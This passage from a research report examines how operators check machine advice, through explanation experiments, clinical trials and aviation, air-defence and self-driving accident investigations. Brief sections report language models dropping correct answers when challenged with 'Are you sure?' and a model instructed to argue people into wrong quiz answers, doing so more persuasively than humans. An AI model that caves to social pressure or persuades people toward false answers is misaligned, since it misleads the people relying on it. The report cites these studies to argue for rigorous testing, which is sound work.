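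*Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* tests the effect of using fewer operators, with participants who had unusually long experience of flying military drones (four to eight years). A team of three operators with three drones missed 1% of vehicles entering or leaving the area, while one operator with three drones and extra software missed 3%. The lone operator, who had nobody to coordinate with, reported the same vehicle twice much less often (8% of cases against 25%) and stabilised the mission in 3.5 minutes instead of 13. Whether the reduction in staff justifies the additional missed vehicles depends on what those vehicles carry. The study had only eight participants in this condition, and because the software also differed between the two arrangements, the results do not separate the effect of fewer people from that of better tools.

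### Laboratory teams and working crews

Chen and colleagues cite a review of 76 studies of human-autonomy teams, most of which took place in laboratories. A student who fails at a task learned that morning loses at most a small bonus, while a doctor who overrules an alert may have to explain a death. Fear of blame could make the doctor check more carefully, or accept the machine's advice because it is easier to defend. Experiments without real consequences cannot show which effect occurs, and the difference matters for estimating how often operators catch errors.

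Training could also shift the results in either direction. Teams outperformed both members when the operator was the stronger partner, which is more likely with experienced operators because they know more. But experienced operators have had longer to get used to a machine that is nearly always right. A 40-minute mission is long enough to observe boredom but not the loss of skill that Bainbridge described, which takes months.

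Experimenters have to make machine errors common enough to study. At work, an operator whose machine is wrong once in 10,000 decisions might see a single error in years, long after losing the habit of checking. Operators therefore probably catch a larger share of errors in the laboratory than at work, and a regulator who used the laboratory rate in a safety case would overstate the value of human review.

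Some experiments also used a hidden person to play the machine. That person can produce any behaviour the design calls for, but will not reproduce the strange mistakes of a real system. Even with a real machine, the result applies only to the version tested. If an update makes the machine more accurate than its operator, a team that used to outperform both of its members may start to do worse than the machine alone, even though the operator is as skilled as before and every test of the new software shows an improvement.

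## Experiments on explanation and dialogue

Designers usually want explanations to help operators use good advice and notice bad advice. Brookings' *The testing and explainability challenge facing human-machine teaming* claims that operators in military teams will hesitate to act on a machine's decision if they don't understand it, and that an explanation can reveal that the machine used inappropriate criteria. But an explanation that only makes operators more willing to agree would also lead them to accept more wrong advice.

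To separate these effects, researchers have the machine give some wrong recommendations and measure two rates. Correct acceptance is the share of right recommendations that operators accept, and correct rejection is the share of wrong ones that they reject. An operator who catches most errors can still do more harm than good by rejecting too much good advice. In the expected-loss comparison, correct rejection is d, and correct acceptance is 1 − f.

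Studies that report only overall accuracy, or test only correct advice, cannot show whether explanations help people reject incorrect advice. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions and to 88.5% when an explanation was added, though the second gain could be due to chance. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only cases in which the advice was correct.

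### Choosing between unmanned vehicles

Several experiments use a simulated task in which a participant chooses one of two unmanned vehicles for a mission. The better choice depends on travel time, fuel use, how easily others could detect the vehicle, and conditions along the route. A program recommends one vehicle, and the participant accepts the recommendation or chooses the other vehicle.

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) had 131 students each complete 200 missions with a program that was right 75% of the time. At low transparency, the program showed only how it had weighted the three factors. At high transparency, it also showed how it had calculated each score and which conditions it had included. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues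 (2023) compared medium and high transparency in 193 people. Half of them used a program that was 65% reliable, and the other half used one that was 90% reliable.

| Measure | Tatasciore and colleagues, low to high | Gegoff and colleagues, medium to high |
|---|---|---|
| Correct acceptance | 86% to 91% | 88% to 94% |
| Correct rejection | 72% to 73% | No significant change |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.7 to 10.7 seconds | 18.0 to 13.5 seconds |
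| Reported workload | 4.5 to 4.2 out of 10 | 57.6 to 53.0 out of 100 |

Gegoff and colleagues used a stricter measure of correct acceptance, which also required participants to recognise whether the program's information was accurate. In both experiments, greater transparency made decisions faster and easier but did not significantly improve the rejection of wrong advice. Participants could have found the errors, because at high transparency the display showed a wrong number or left out a condition that was visible on the map.

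The explanations were still useful. With q = 0.95, W = 1,000 and M = 100 in the expected-loss comparison, the change in Tatasciore's rates would cut the harm from wrong rejections from 13.3 to about 8.6, while the harm prevented would rise only from 36 to 36.5. Explanation would make the operator's review more useful almost entirely because the operator would reject good advice less often.

With high transparency, participants in Gegoff's study rejected 76% of the wrong recommendations from the less reliable program but only 65% of those from the more reliable one. They may have looked less closely at the explanations when the program was usually right, though the study could not distinguish this from looking and failing to understand. In a similar experiment, participants could check the advice with a calculator for a small financial penalty. Greater transparency led them to check less,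 and their decisions were no more accurate.

An earlier experiment by Mercado and colleagues, *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016), had a better result. Transparency improved both correct acceptance and correct rejection without slowing responses or increasing workload. The 2022 review *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* describes similar improvements in another study.

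A difference in the errors may explain this. Mercado's program was wrong because it lacked information that participants had, such as a commander's intentions, so they could compare its reasons with what they already knew. Tatasciore's participants had to find a mistake in the program's own working. An explanation may therefore give much more help to a pilot who has heard on the radio that Northfield's runway is blocked than to one who sees only a faulty estimate of the battery's charge.

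More explanation does not always help. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) describes an experiment with a robot that carries supplies for a squad of soldiers. Participants understood the robot's behaviour better when the display added predicted outcomes, but information about uncertainty brought no further benefit. The paper also describes work on a program that suggested convoy routes. In one experiment, access to the program's reasons reduced complacency, but adding information that created ambiguity increased it again. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* that people did not get better results by choosing the level of transparency themselves.

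Tatasciore's 2024 experiment also tested statements of confidence, which EASA wants explanations to include. Participants rejected 74% of wrong recommendations when the program was "somewhat" confident, compared with 64% when it was "highly" confident. They also accepted fewer right recommendations when confidence was lower, so the statements did not improve accuracy overall. In an earlier study cited by Tatasciore and colleagues, updates on the system's confidence made pilots dealing with aircraft icing less prone to automation bias, but many routinely rejected low-confidence advice, even when it was right.

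### Clinicians and biased advice

The clearest medical test is a randomised study by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They gave 457 hospital clinicians in 13 American states written cases of acute respiratory failure, with chest X-rays. For each case, the clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were to be causes. They assessed two cases without AI, then six with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. About half the clinicians also saw heatmaps highlighting the parts of an X-ray that most influenced a prediction.

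| Condition | Diagnostic accuracy compared with the 73.0% baseline |
|---|---|
| Standard model, no explanation | +2.9 percentage points |
| Standard model with heatmap | +4.4 |
| Biased model, no explanation | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered an estimated 2.3 points of the loss caused by the biased model (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). A useful effect is therefore possible, but even the upper end of the interval would leave more than a third of the loss in place.

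The heatmaps made the bias fairly obvious. One biased model predicted pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over, and its heatmap highlighted low bone density instead of the lungs. In the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour said that clinicians had to understand both the explanation and what it was communicating. The heatmap showed where the model found its evidence, but a clinician still had to work out that low bone density indicated age and that the model was using age as a substitute for signs of disease.

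The Hospitalist reports that the harm came mainly from lower specificity, meaning clinicians diagnosed conditions the patients did not have. It also notes that the study was an online survey, that its participants were younger than average, and that clinicians in other specialties might have understood the images better. Radiologists, for instance, might have been quicker to question a model that ignored the lungs. Still, the clinicians in the study followed bad advice even though they could see part of the basis for it. This is a serious problem for the FDA's exemption for decision support, which relies on clinicians being able to review the basis of a recommendation.

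Explanations can reduce over-reliance when they make an answer easy to check. In 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues reported five studies with 731 participants, in which an AI suggested the exit from a maze. For hard mazes, a highlighted path helped people catch wrong suggestions, because following a line is much easier than solving the maze. A heatmap does not make a pneumonia diagnosis easier to check in the same way, because the doctor still has to make the diagnosis to know whether the model is right.

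### Clinicians who consult a language model

Clinicians can ask a language model follow-up questions, which a heatmap does not allow. In a 2025 trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues, 92 physicians decided how to manage written cases using conventional resources, with or without GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher but took about two minutes longer per case. A doctor choosing a long-term treatment usually has that extra time, unlike a pilot with ten seconds to choose an airport. The trial also found no clear difference in scores between physicians using GPT-4 and GPT-4 working alone.

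A smaller 2025 trial by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues isolated the effect of model errors, which the previous trial had not done. It involved 44 physicians in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in using AI. Both groups could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, but the researchers deliberately inserted errors into one group's recommendations for three of the six cases. That group scored 73%, against 85% for the other. Training did not prevent harm from the errors, but the trial had no untrained group, so it could not measure whether training reduced the harm.

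A 2026 study by Andrew Bean and colleagues shows how information can get lost in conversation. The 1,298 participants, all members of the British public, used language models to work out what was wrong in medical scenarios and what to do about it. The models alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, while people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a control group. Users often left out important details or failed to take up a correct suggestion. Clinicians would know better which details matter, but a certifier who tested only the model would have missed these failures.

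### Time pressure and answering first

Operators check advice less well under time pressure, even when the explanation is good. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft gave participants either 25 or 12 seconds for the vehicle task. With 12 seconds, participants used the advice less accurately and reported a higher workload. Greater transparency improved accuracy overall, but it did not offset the effect of the shorter limit.

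This supports EASA's view that a long explanation has little place in a time-critical situation, but not the idea that a shorter explanation adequately makes up for a lack of time. The participants' 12 seconds is close to the pilot's ten, and they did not have to fly a failing aircraft. In medicine, *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians* gave all physicians the same limit of two minutes per case, so the trial could not measure the effect of having less time.

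One way to make people think for themselves is to ask for their answer before showing them the machine's. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this in 2021 with 199 people who chose healthier ingredients for meals. They compared ordinary explanations with three designs that interrupted quick agreement by making participants answer first, wait for the advice, or ask for it. Taken together, these designs reduced acceptance of wrong advice more than ordinary explanations did. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so a manufacturer that relied on customer satisfaction would probably remove them.

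Answering first can also make people too attached to their own view. In a 2022 study by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays and saw the AI's findings either from the start or after recording a provisional answer. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. In the trial *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians who gave their opinion before seeing the model's did no better than those who saw the model's first.

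Recording several answers also helps researchers see which part of the advice changed someone's mind. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* had clinicians choose an insulin dose alone, then with the AI's dose, then with the AI's dose and an explanation. In ten cases, the researchers secretly replaced the real explanation with a faulty one. An authority could ask for a similar trial, because an explanation that has the same effect when it is wrong doesn't help people check the advice.

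Suppose that answering first takes an extra ten seconds, raises d from 0.6 to 0.7 and leaves f unchanged. If q = 0.95, W = 1,000 and each second of delay causes half a unit of harm, answering first prevents five more units of harm, but the delay causes five. The extra step would be worthwhile on most wards, where ten seconds rarely matter, but not in an air-defence unit.

### Cockpit and air-traffic-control simulations

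In a 2024 study, Zelun Tony Zhang and other researchers in Germany tested a design close to the diversion example. They had 32 professional pilots make diversion decisions with different kinds of support. One design recommended airports once a problem arose. Another gave pilots continuous information about their options during the flight, so they had begun to form a view before a problem arose. Pilots decided faster when they had both kinds of support, and continuous support helped them think about factors the system did not cover. Several pilots were more interested in gathering information quickly than in getting a recommendation. Continuous support may offer a way round the ten-second problem, because much of the explanation can come before the emergency.

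Disagreement is harder to test when professionals have different but acceptable solutions. In a European project on air traffic control, Brian Hilburn, Carl Westin and Clark Borst recorded how 16 controllers resolved conflicts between aircraft, then later showed them their own solutions disguised as advice from a machine. Controllers accepted these more often than a colleague's different solution but still rejected some of them. Such a rejection caught an error only if the controller's original solution had been wrong. To measure correct rejection in such work, a certifier needs cases with a clearly unsafe answer.

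None of these operators could change the machine's reasoning by arguing with it. In a NASA simulation that came closer, Summer Brandt and colleagues had participants follow flights from a ground station that ranked diversion airports, showed the reasons for its ranking and let them change how much each factor counted. Participants preferred this to a station without these features and said it reduced their workload. But their opinions may not reflect performance. In the drone experiments, crews who believed their pilot was synthetic liked the pilot more but performed worse. The DLR simulations of a digital air traffic controller likewise measured how much traffic the whole system could handle, not whether discussion corrected mistakes.

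A machine that accepts arguments can also accept bad ones. In 2023, Philippe Laban and colleagues asked language models questions and then challenged their answers, for example with "Are you sure?" The models changed their answers 46% of the time on average, and their accuracy fell by 17%. Newer models may resist such challenges better. Even so, anyone testing a dialogue interface should raise both mistaken and sound objections and count how often it yields to each.

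### Arguing people out of correct answers

A fluent argument can make a correct operator change their mind. Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) had people answer quiz questions while either the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a paid human talked with them and tried to steer them towards a right or wrong answer. The model was more persuasive than the humans in both directions, raising accuracy when it argued for right answers and lowering it when it argued for wrong ones. The researchers had instructed the model to mislead in the second case, which no aircraft manufacturer would do, but a cockpit system with faulty data could argue just as fluently for the wrong airport.

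People may defer to a machine even when it gives no argument. In two experiments by Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024), participants briefly saw images of possible targets, classed them as enemies or civilians, and decided whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could revise their answers. They changed their minds in most cases where the robot disagreed, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%. Answering before the robot did not by itself protect their judgement. Seeing the images so briefly probably left participants unsure of what they had seen, but an air-defence crew looking at an ambiguous track may be just as unsure.

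A second machine that argues the other side may help an operator judge a machine's advice. In a 2024 study by Akbir Khan and colleagues, people answered questions about stories they could not read in full. They were right 88% of the time after two language models had argued for opposing answers, compared with 60% without the debate. A hospital could use such a debate for a difficult but non-urgent diagnosis, but the pilot in the ten-second diversion would not have time to hear the second argument.

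### Evidence for EASA's dialogue objectives

These experiments most strongly support the objectives about information from the machine, and most weakly support those that require the machine to understand the operator.

| Objective | Experimental support |
|---|---|
| HF-02: improve the operator's awareness | Some, from the squad-robot experiment |
| HF-04: ask for a cross-check | Indirect and mixed: answering first reduces reliance on wrong advice, but sometimes on right advice too |
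| HF-05: argue for a better plan | Machines can change people's minds, for worse as well as better |
| HF-08: offer alternatives with reasons | Good for accepting right advice, mixed for rejecting wrong advice |
| HF-09: change the division of tasks | Some, from the experiments on task allocation, though operators' awareness can suffer |
| HF-03 and HF-06: take in the operator's corrections and arguments | Favourable opinions from the NASA simulation, but no test of whether corrections led to better decisions |
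| HF-01 and HF-07: represent the operator's state and detect poor decisions in time-critical situations | None |
| HF-10 to HF-16: manage spoken dialogue and its misunderstandings | None |

HF-07 most needs a direct test, because an alert about a poor decision arrives when the operator has the least time to respond. Researchers could run a simulator trial in which some pilots hear by radio that Northfield's runway is blocked, but the machine doesn't receive the message and objects when they continue to Easton. Other pilots would make a real mistake and receive the same alert. Researchers would then compare how many pilots in each group changed course.

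## Accident investigations

Accident investigations show what trained operators did when a real machine was wrong, late or in conflict with another source, and lives depended on their response.

### Überlingen: two orders and two crews

On 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that tracks nearby aircraft and issues a spoken "resolution advisory" when a collision is close. The two units coordinate their advisories so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend".

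Germany's accident bureau, the BFU, reconstructed the last minute from flight recorders, radar and a memory chip from the Tupolev's TCAS. The times below come from its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend quickly |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend; both start to descend |
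| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot says that TCAS says "climb"; the pilot in command answers that the controller is guiding them down |
| 29 | The controller repeats the order to descend |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports a TCAS descent, but the controller does not hear it |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to increase its climb |

The controller was working alone at two workstations while his colleague rested. Maintenance had switched off the visual alert that would have warned him about two and a half minutes before the collision, and nobody had told him. The main telephone lines were also down, so a German controller who saw the danger could not reach him. He did not know that TCAS had contradicted his order. His radar screen could not have shown the Boeing descending until 20 seconds before the collision, and by then he had turned to another aircraft.

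The rules did not clearly establish whose order took priority. International procedures at the time left pilots "full authority" to choose how to resolve a conflict. The Tupolev's manual prohibited manoeuvres against an advisory, but it also described air traffic control as the most important means of avoiding a collision. The Boeing's operator told its crews never to manoeuvre against an advisory. According to FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, investigators concluded that both crews were following procedures as they had learned them. Each crew's training was consistent with approved procedures, but nobody had made the two sets of procedures compatible.

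TCAS's designers had assumed that crews would respond within about five seconds and would not fly in the opposite direction to its instructions. The Tupolev's pilots had studied the system but had never practised with it in a simulator, because their simulators did not have it. Even the Boeing's crew, which the BFU judged to have reacted correctly, needed 12 seconds to reach the required rate of descent.

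There had been a warning 17 months earlier near Yaizu in Japan, when a controller confused two flight numbers and the crew of a Boeing 747 followed his order to descend although TCAS had told them to climb. The other aircraft was also descending, following its own TCAS advisory. The aircraft narrowly missed each other, but the violent evasive manoeuvre injured about 100 people.

### The priority rule

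Three months after Überlingen, BFU recommended that pilots should have to follow a resolution advisory whatever the controller said. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) changed its procedures accordingly. The European version, which the United Kingdom has kept in CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, requires pilots to:

- follow the advisory immediately, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft
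- follow it even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction
- never manoeuvre in the opposite direction
- tell the controller as soon as their workload permits.

Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's flight path until the pilot reports "clear of conflict". The controller also stops being responsible for separating that aircraft from others affected by the manoeuvre. The controller becomes responsible again after acknowledging that the aircraft has resumed its clearance, or when the crew accepts a new one.

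The TCAS rule is the clearest case of regulators assigning authority in advance. On the ten-level scale of automation, TCAS only suggests an action, which the pilot carries out. The rule makes that suggestion nearly an order without changing the machine. It also transfers responsibility along with authority, unlike EASA's Level 2B.

There were good reasons to rank the advisory above the controller. TCAS issues an advisory only when normal separation has already failed. It also coordinates the two aircraft, while a controller may be speaking to one crew without knowing what the other has heard. According to ICAO, advisories usually come 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach, which leaves no time for discussion by radio. A pilot who follows the controller while the other pilot follows TCAS may be worse off than if neither crew had TCAS.

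However, a priority rule does not ensure that pilots comply. Drozdowski and Michalski's *What's Going On Up There?* used radar data covering nine million flight hours over Europe and classed only 38% of advisories as followed. In 58% of cases, pilots did not follow the advisory or flew in the opposite direction. IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a joint reminder from the controllers' and pilots' federations, puts opposite manoeuvres alone at 34%.

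In these figures, a pilot who climbs too slowly has not followed a climb advisory, but is much safer than one who descends. Compliance with some types of advisory was better when the advisory lasted at least 12 seconds, which suggests that some pilots responded late rather than refusing to comply. FlightGlobal reports that Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation behind the study, considered itself "not well placed" to determine whether incorrect responses had made flying less safe. Even so, the results fall far short of the prompt response that the system's design depends on.

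Part of the problem may be the exception for safety. EASA warned that crews could read some flight manuals as permission to disregard an advisory if they thought they could see the other aircraft. At night or at high closing speeds, pilots can easily misjudge another aircraft's path or look at the wrong aircraft. Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* describes a technical remedy, a function that links TCAS to the autopilot and flight director so that the aircraft can fly the manoeuvre itself unless the pilot vetoes it.

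### Patriot in Iraq: a minute to decide and nothing to check

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three people. The system had classified one aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the other as a ballistic missile. In a third incident, an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery that its pilot mistook for an enemy one.

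The Defense Science Board (2005) examined all three incidents for the Pentagon. It described Patriot's operating protocol as "largely automatic" and found that the army had trained operators to trust the software. That approach suited the heavy missile attacks that Patriot was designed to counter. But in Iraq, Patriot faced nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights.

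There were so many friendly aircraft that even very rare errors could account for a large share of Patriot's targets. Patriot engaged all nine missiles and shot down two friendly aircraft. Even if it had made no other false identifications, only nine of its eleven targets, or 82%, would have been hostile. That is well below the 95% accuracy assumed in the earlier expected-loss comparison, although the system misidentified only a tiny fraction of the aircraft that flew past it. A test consisting mostly of incoming missiles would have given a much higher percentage.

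The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. It concluded that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. The crew thought the aircraft was a missile heading for them. They had trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had practised on generic threats rather than on recognising false alarms.

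An extra minute helps operators little unless they have independent information. The electronic system that identifies friendly aircraft "performed very poorly" in Iraq, according to the Defense Science Board, as it had in many exercises. Data from other radars did not reliably reach the batteries, so a battery could be "very much alone". The crew that fired on the Tornado was missing part of its communications equipment and had to relay messages through another battery. The crew could delay or refuse to fire, but had little information on which to base a refusal.

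In the F/A-18 case, by contrast, Paul Scharre writes in *Army of None* that an officer ordered the launchers readied so the battery could fire if the apparent missile proved real. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. The officer meant to keep the decision open, but the order removed the last barrier to a launch. If a control prepares a weapon in one mode and fires it in another, the crew may authorize a launch without knowing it.

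The Defense Science Board recommended more operator oversight and control, with changes to software, displays and training. It also called for better identification equipment, better links between air-defence systems and safe corridors for returning aircraft. These would give crews other ways to tell a friendly aircraft from a missile. The board still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, because no ballistic missile caused coalition forces damage or loss of life.

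### Boeing 737 MAX: the pilot in the safety case

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The two accidents killed 346 people. On both flights, a faulty reading from one sensor activated MCAS, software that moved the horizontal stabiliser to push the nose down. Boeing had added MCAS to make the 737 MAX handle like earlier 737s when its nose was high.

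Soon after take-off, Lion Air's pilots felt the control column shake, which warns of a stall, and saw conflicting speed and altitude readings. They received no alert that MCAS was moving the stabiliser, and their manual did not describe the system. The captain used electric trim to raise the nose more than 20 times, but MCAS could activate again five seconds after each correction. He then handed control to the first officer, who made shorter corrections, and the aircraft dived, ending the flight after about 11 minutes.

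The pilots had formal authority over MCAS because they could override it or use the cutout switches to turn off the electric trim, but unless they used the switches, each override expired after a few seconds. The Ethiopian crew knew about MCAS from a warning issued after the first accident, and they used the switches about 35 seconds after MCAS first activated. But the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the trim wheel by hand. They restored power to the electric trim, MCAS activated again, and the aircraft crashed.

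In its safety assessment, Boeing expected that if MCAS activated by mistake, pilots would recognise the problem, pull back on the control column, trim the aircraft and, if necessary, use the cutout switches. On that basis, it classed the failure as "major", a category less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". This classification helped justify a design that relied on one sensor, so the assumption about pilots affected how reliable the machine had to be.

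A congressional investigation reported in 2020 that the guidelines were based on pilots responding within four seconds, although a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator in 2012 and judged the outcome catastrophic. MCAS moved the stabiliser by about 0.27 degrees a second, up to 2.5 degrees each time it activated. The stabiliser would therefore have moved about 1.1 degrees after four seconds and the full 2.5 degrees after ten.

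The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) explained in 2019 why real crews did not respond as assumed. Boeing had tested unintended MCAS activation in a simulator, but without the sensor failure that could cause it. Its test pilots therefore dealt with a single fault, without the shaking control column and the speed and altitude warnings, each of which had its own procedure. The airline pilots had to work out which of these symptoms mattered most.

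### Certification delegated to the manufacturer

American law allows the FAA to authorise a manufacturer's employees to do certification work on its behalf. This is practical because the FAA does not have enough specialists to examine every part of an airliner, and the manufacturer's engineers know the design best. But those employees still work for a company that wants its aircraft approved on time. By the late stages of the MAX programme, the FAA had delegated most of the certification work to Boeing.

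An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments, through groups that did not compare what they knew. Late in development, Boeing had expanded MCAS to operate at lower speeds and move the stabiliser further. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, the company admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training about this expansion. Other FAA officials, who assessed the aircraft itself, knew about it, so the two groups were working from different descriptions of the system.

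Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The FAA may not delegate findings of compliance for new or unusual critical design features until it has reviewed and validated the underlying human-factors assumptions. Manufacturers must disclose systems that can change an aircraft's path without a pilot's command. The FAA must also approve the employees who act on its behalf, and the Act penalises managers who interfere with their work.

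The Act keeps delegation, but the regulator must decide whether the expected human response is believable. The Act sets no pass mark for this, and neither does EASA when it asks whether a human role is realistic. The redesigned MCAS relies less on the pilots' response. It compares two sensors, activates only once for each event, and cannot push the nose down harder than pilots can counter by pulling on the column. Pilots must also train for it in a simulator.

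### Uber in Tempe: a supervisor without a warning

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car with Uber's automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety operator sat behind the wheel to take over if needed. According to the NTSB's 2019 report, the system first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. Its classification of her changed between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and with each change it discarded her earlier movements, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path. It also had no provision for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

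The system recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking by one second in such cases, because false alarms could make the car brake needlessly. During that second, the system was supposed to check the hazard or the operator was supposed to take control. But the operator received no alert until the second was over, 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber had also set the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to be off whenever its own system was driving.

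The car was travelling at about 20 metres a second and, by a rough calculation, would have needed about 29 metres to stop under hard braking (7 metres per second squared). At 5.6 seconds before impact it was about 110 metres away, far enough for an attentive driver to stop. At 1.2 seconds it was only 24 metres away, too close to stop, but immediate hard braking would have cut the speed at which it hit Herzberg from 39 mph to about 18 mph (8 metres a second).

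The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up one second before it. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision and a lack of measures against complacency. A few months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one. The car had a camera facing the operator, but managers rarely checked the recordings.

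No regulator had approved this arrangement, so unlike the other three cases, this one involved no official finding that could have been wrong. Federal guidance asked companies for a safety self-assessment but did not require one, and Arizona did not require an application to test with an operator on board. The NTSB recommended that the federal and state governments require and evaluate safety plans. Uber put two people back in each car, monitored them in real time, stopped suppressing the braking and left the factory system on. In 2021, the federal road safety agency began requiring companies to report crashes, but it receives these reports only after testing has begun, too late to decide whether to approve the test.

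### Different failures and different remedies

In all four cases, safety depended on a human response that nobody had tested properly in the conditions where it was needed. The Tupolev crew had not practised handling conflicting orders, Patriot crews had little practice with false alarms, Boeing had not simulated the full set of warnings, and Uber relied on one person to stay alert through long, uneventful drives. But the cases do not support a general rule about whether the person or the machine should have final authority.

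| Case | Machine's output | Human response | Would machine priority have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Überlingen | Correct advisories | One crew followed, the other did the opposite | Yes |
| Patriot | False targets | Crews fired, or unintentionally allowed a launch | No |
| 737 MAX | Wrong nose-down commands | Crews resisted | No |
| Tempe | Late recognition, then suppressed braking | None in time | Partly, by reducing the speed |

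TCAS should have priority over the controller for its narrow task because it has information the controller lacks and can coordinate both aircraft. MCAS relied on one sensor, while the pilots had other instruments and could feel what the aircraft was doing. Regulators should therefore ask whether the operator or the machine has better information in the specific emergency, and whether a fault that gives the machine wrong information would also mislead the operator. In the Patriot case, both had wrong information, so giving priority to either would not have been enough.

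The accidents also differed in who was held criminally responsible. A Swiss court convicted four employees of the air navigation company over the Überlingen collision. In Tempe, the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment, while prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber. The operator could stop the car, but her employer had decided how many people would watch the road, which braking systems would be active and when the alert would sound.

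### What accident reports leave out

Investigators mostly study cases in which the defences failed. If crews caught 99 of every 100 machine errors and the hundredth caused a crash, the accident files would contain only the hundredth. Investigators can learn from these files that a kind of error is possible, but not how often operators catch it. The evening before the Lion Air crash, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault. They had a third pilot in the cockpit, used the cutout switches and landed safely. That flight might never have attracted much attention without the crash.

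Learmount describes a near miss in which the crew of a Boeing 767 obeyed a controller's order to climb although TCAS had told them to descend, while an Airbus A319 was climbing on its own advisory. The aircraft passed 400 feet apart vertically and half a kilometre apart horizontally. The 767 crew made almost the same mistake as the Tupolev crew, and a small difference in position and timing prevented a collision. Eurocontrol's radar study is stronger evidence about compliance because it counted advisories whether or not anything went wrong.

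Investigators also cannot recover some facts. BFU offered three possible reasons why the Tupolev's pilot in command followed the controller, but could not determine which applied: he trusted controllers, he had reservations about TCAS, or he did not know that the other aircraft would receive a matching advisory. Each reason would call for a different remedy, and more training on the system would help most with the third. The Defense Science Board likewise reported that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of the Patriot incidents.

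Even well-resourced investigators can disagree about an accident. Ethiopia's final report on Flight 302 attributed the crash to MCAS. The U.S. NTSB agreed that MCAS was a cause, but argued that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures, and complained that the report neglected the crew's performance. Ethiopia had an interest in defending its airline, as the United States did in defending its manufacturer. These interests don't make either account wrong, but a certifier should check the recorded actions and times before accepting either.

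Knowing the outcome also changes how people judge a decision. In a 1991 study by Robert Caplan and colleagues, 112 anaesthetists reviewed cases that were identical except for whether the patient's injury was temporary or permanent. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one reduced the share of "appropriate" ratings for the care by 31 percentage points. A reader who knows that the Tupolev crashed may similarly find the copilot's "climb" decisive, though the pilot in command heard it seconds after an urgent order from a controller who appeared to have seen the danger. To reduce this bias, an authority could give experienced crews the same information in a simulator, without telling them how the flight ended, and record how many climb.

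## Systems in service

Machines already in service differ most clearly in what happens when the person does nothing.

| System | If the person does nothing | Time to check |
|---|---|---|
| Ground-collision avoidance in a fighter | The aircraft pulls up | A few seconds at most |
| Semi-automatic defibrillator | No shock | Seconds |
| Hospital sepsis alert | No treatment | Minutes to hours |
| Target recommendation in the Iran war | No strike | Not public |

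### Fighters that pull up by themselves

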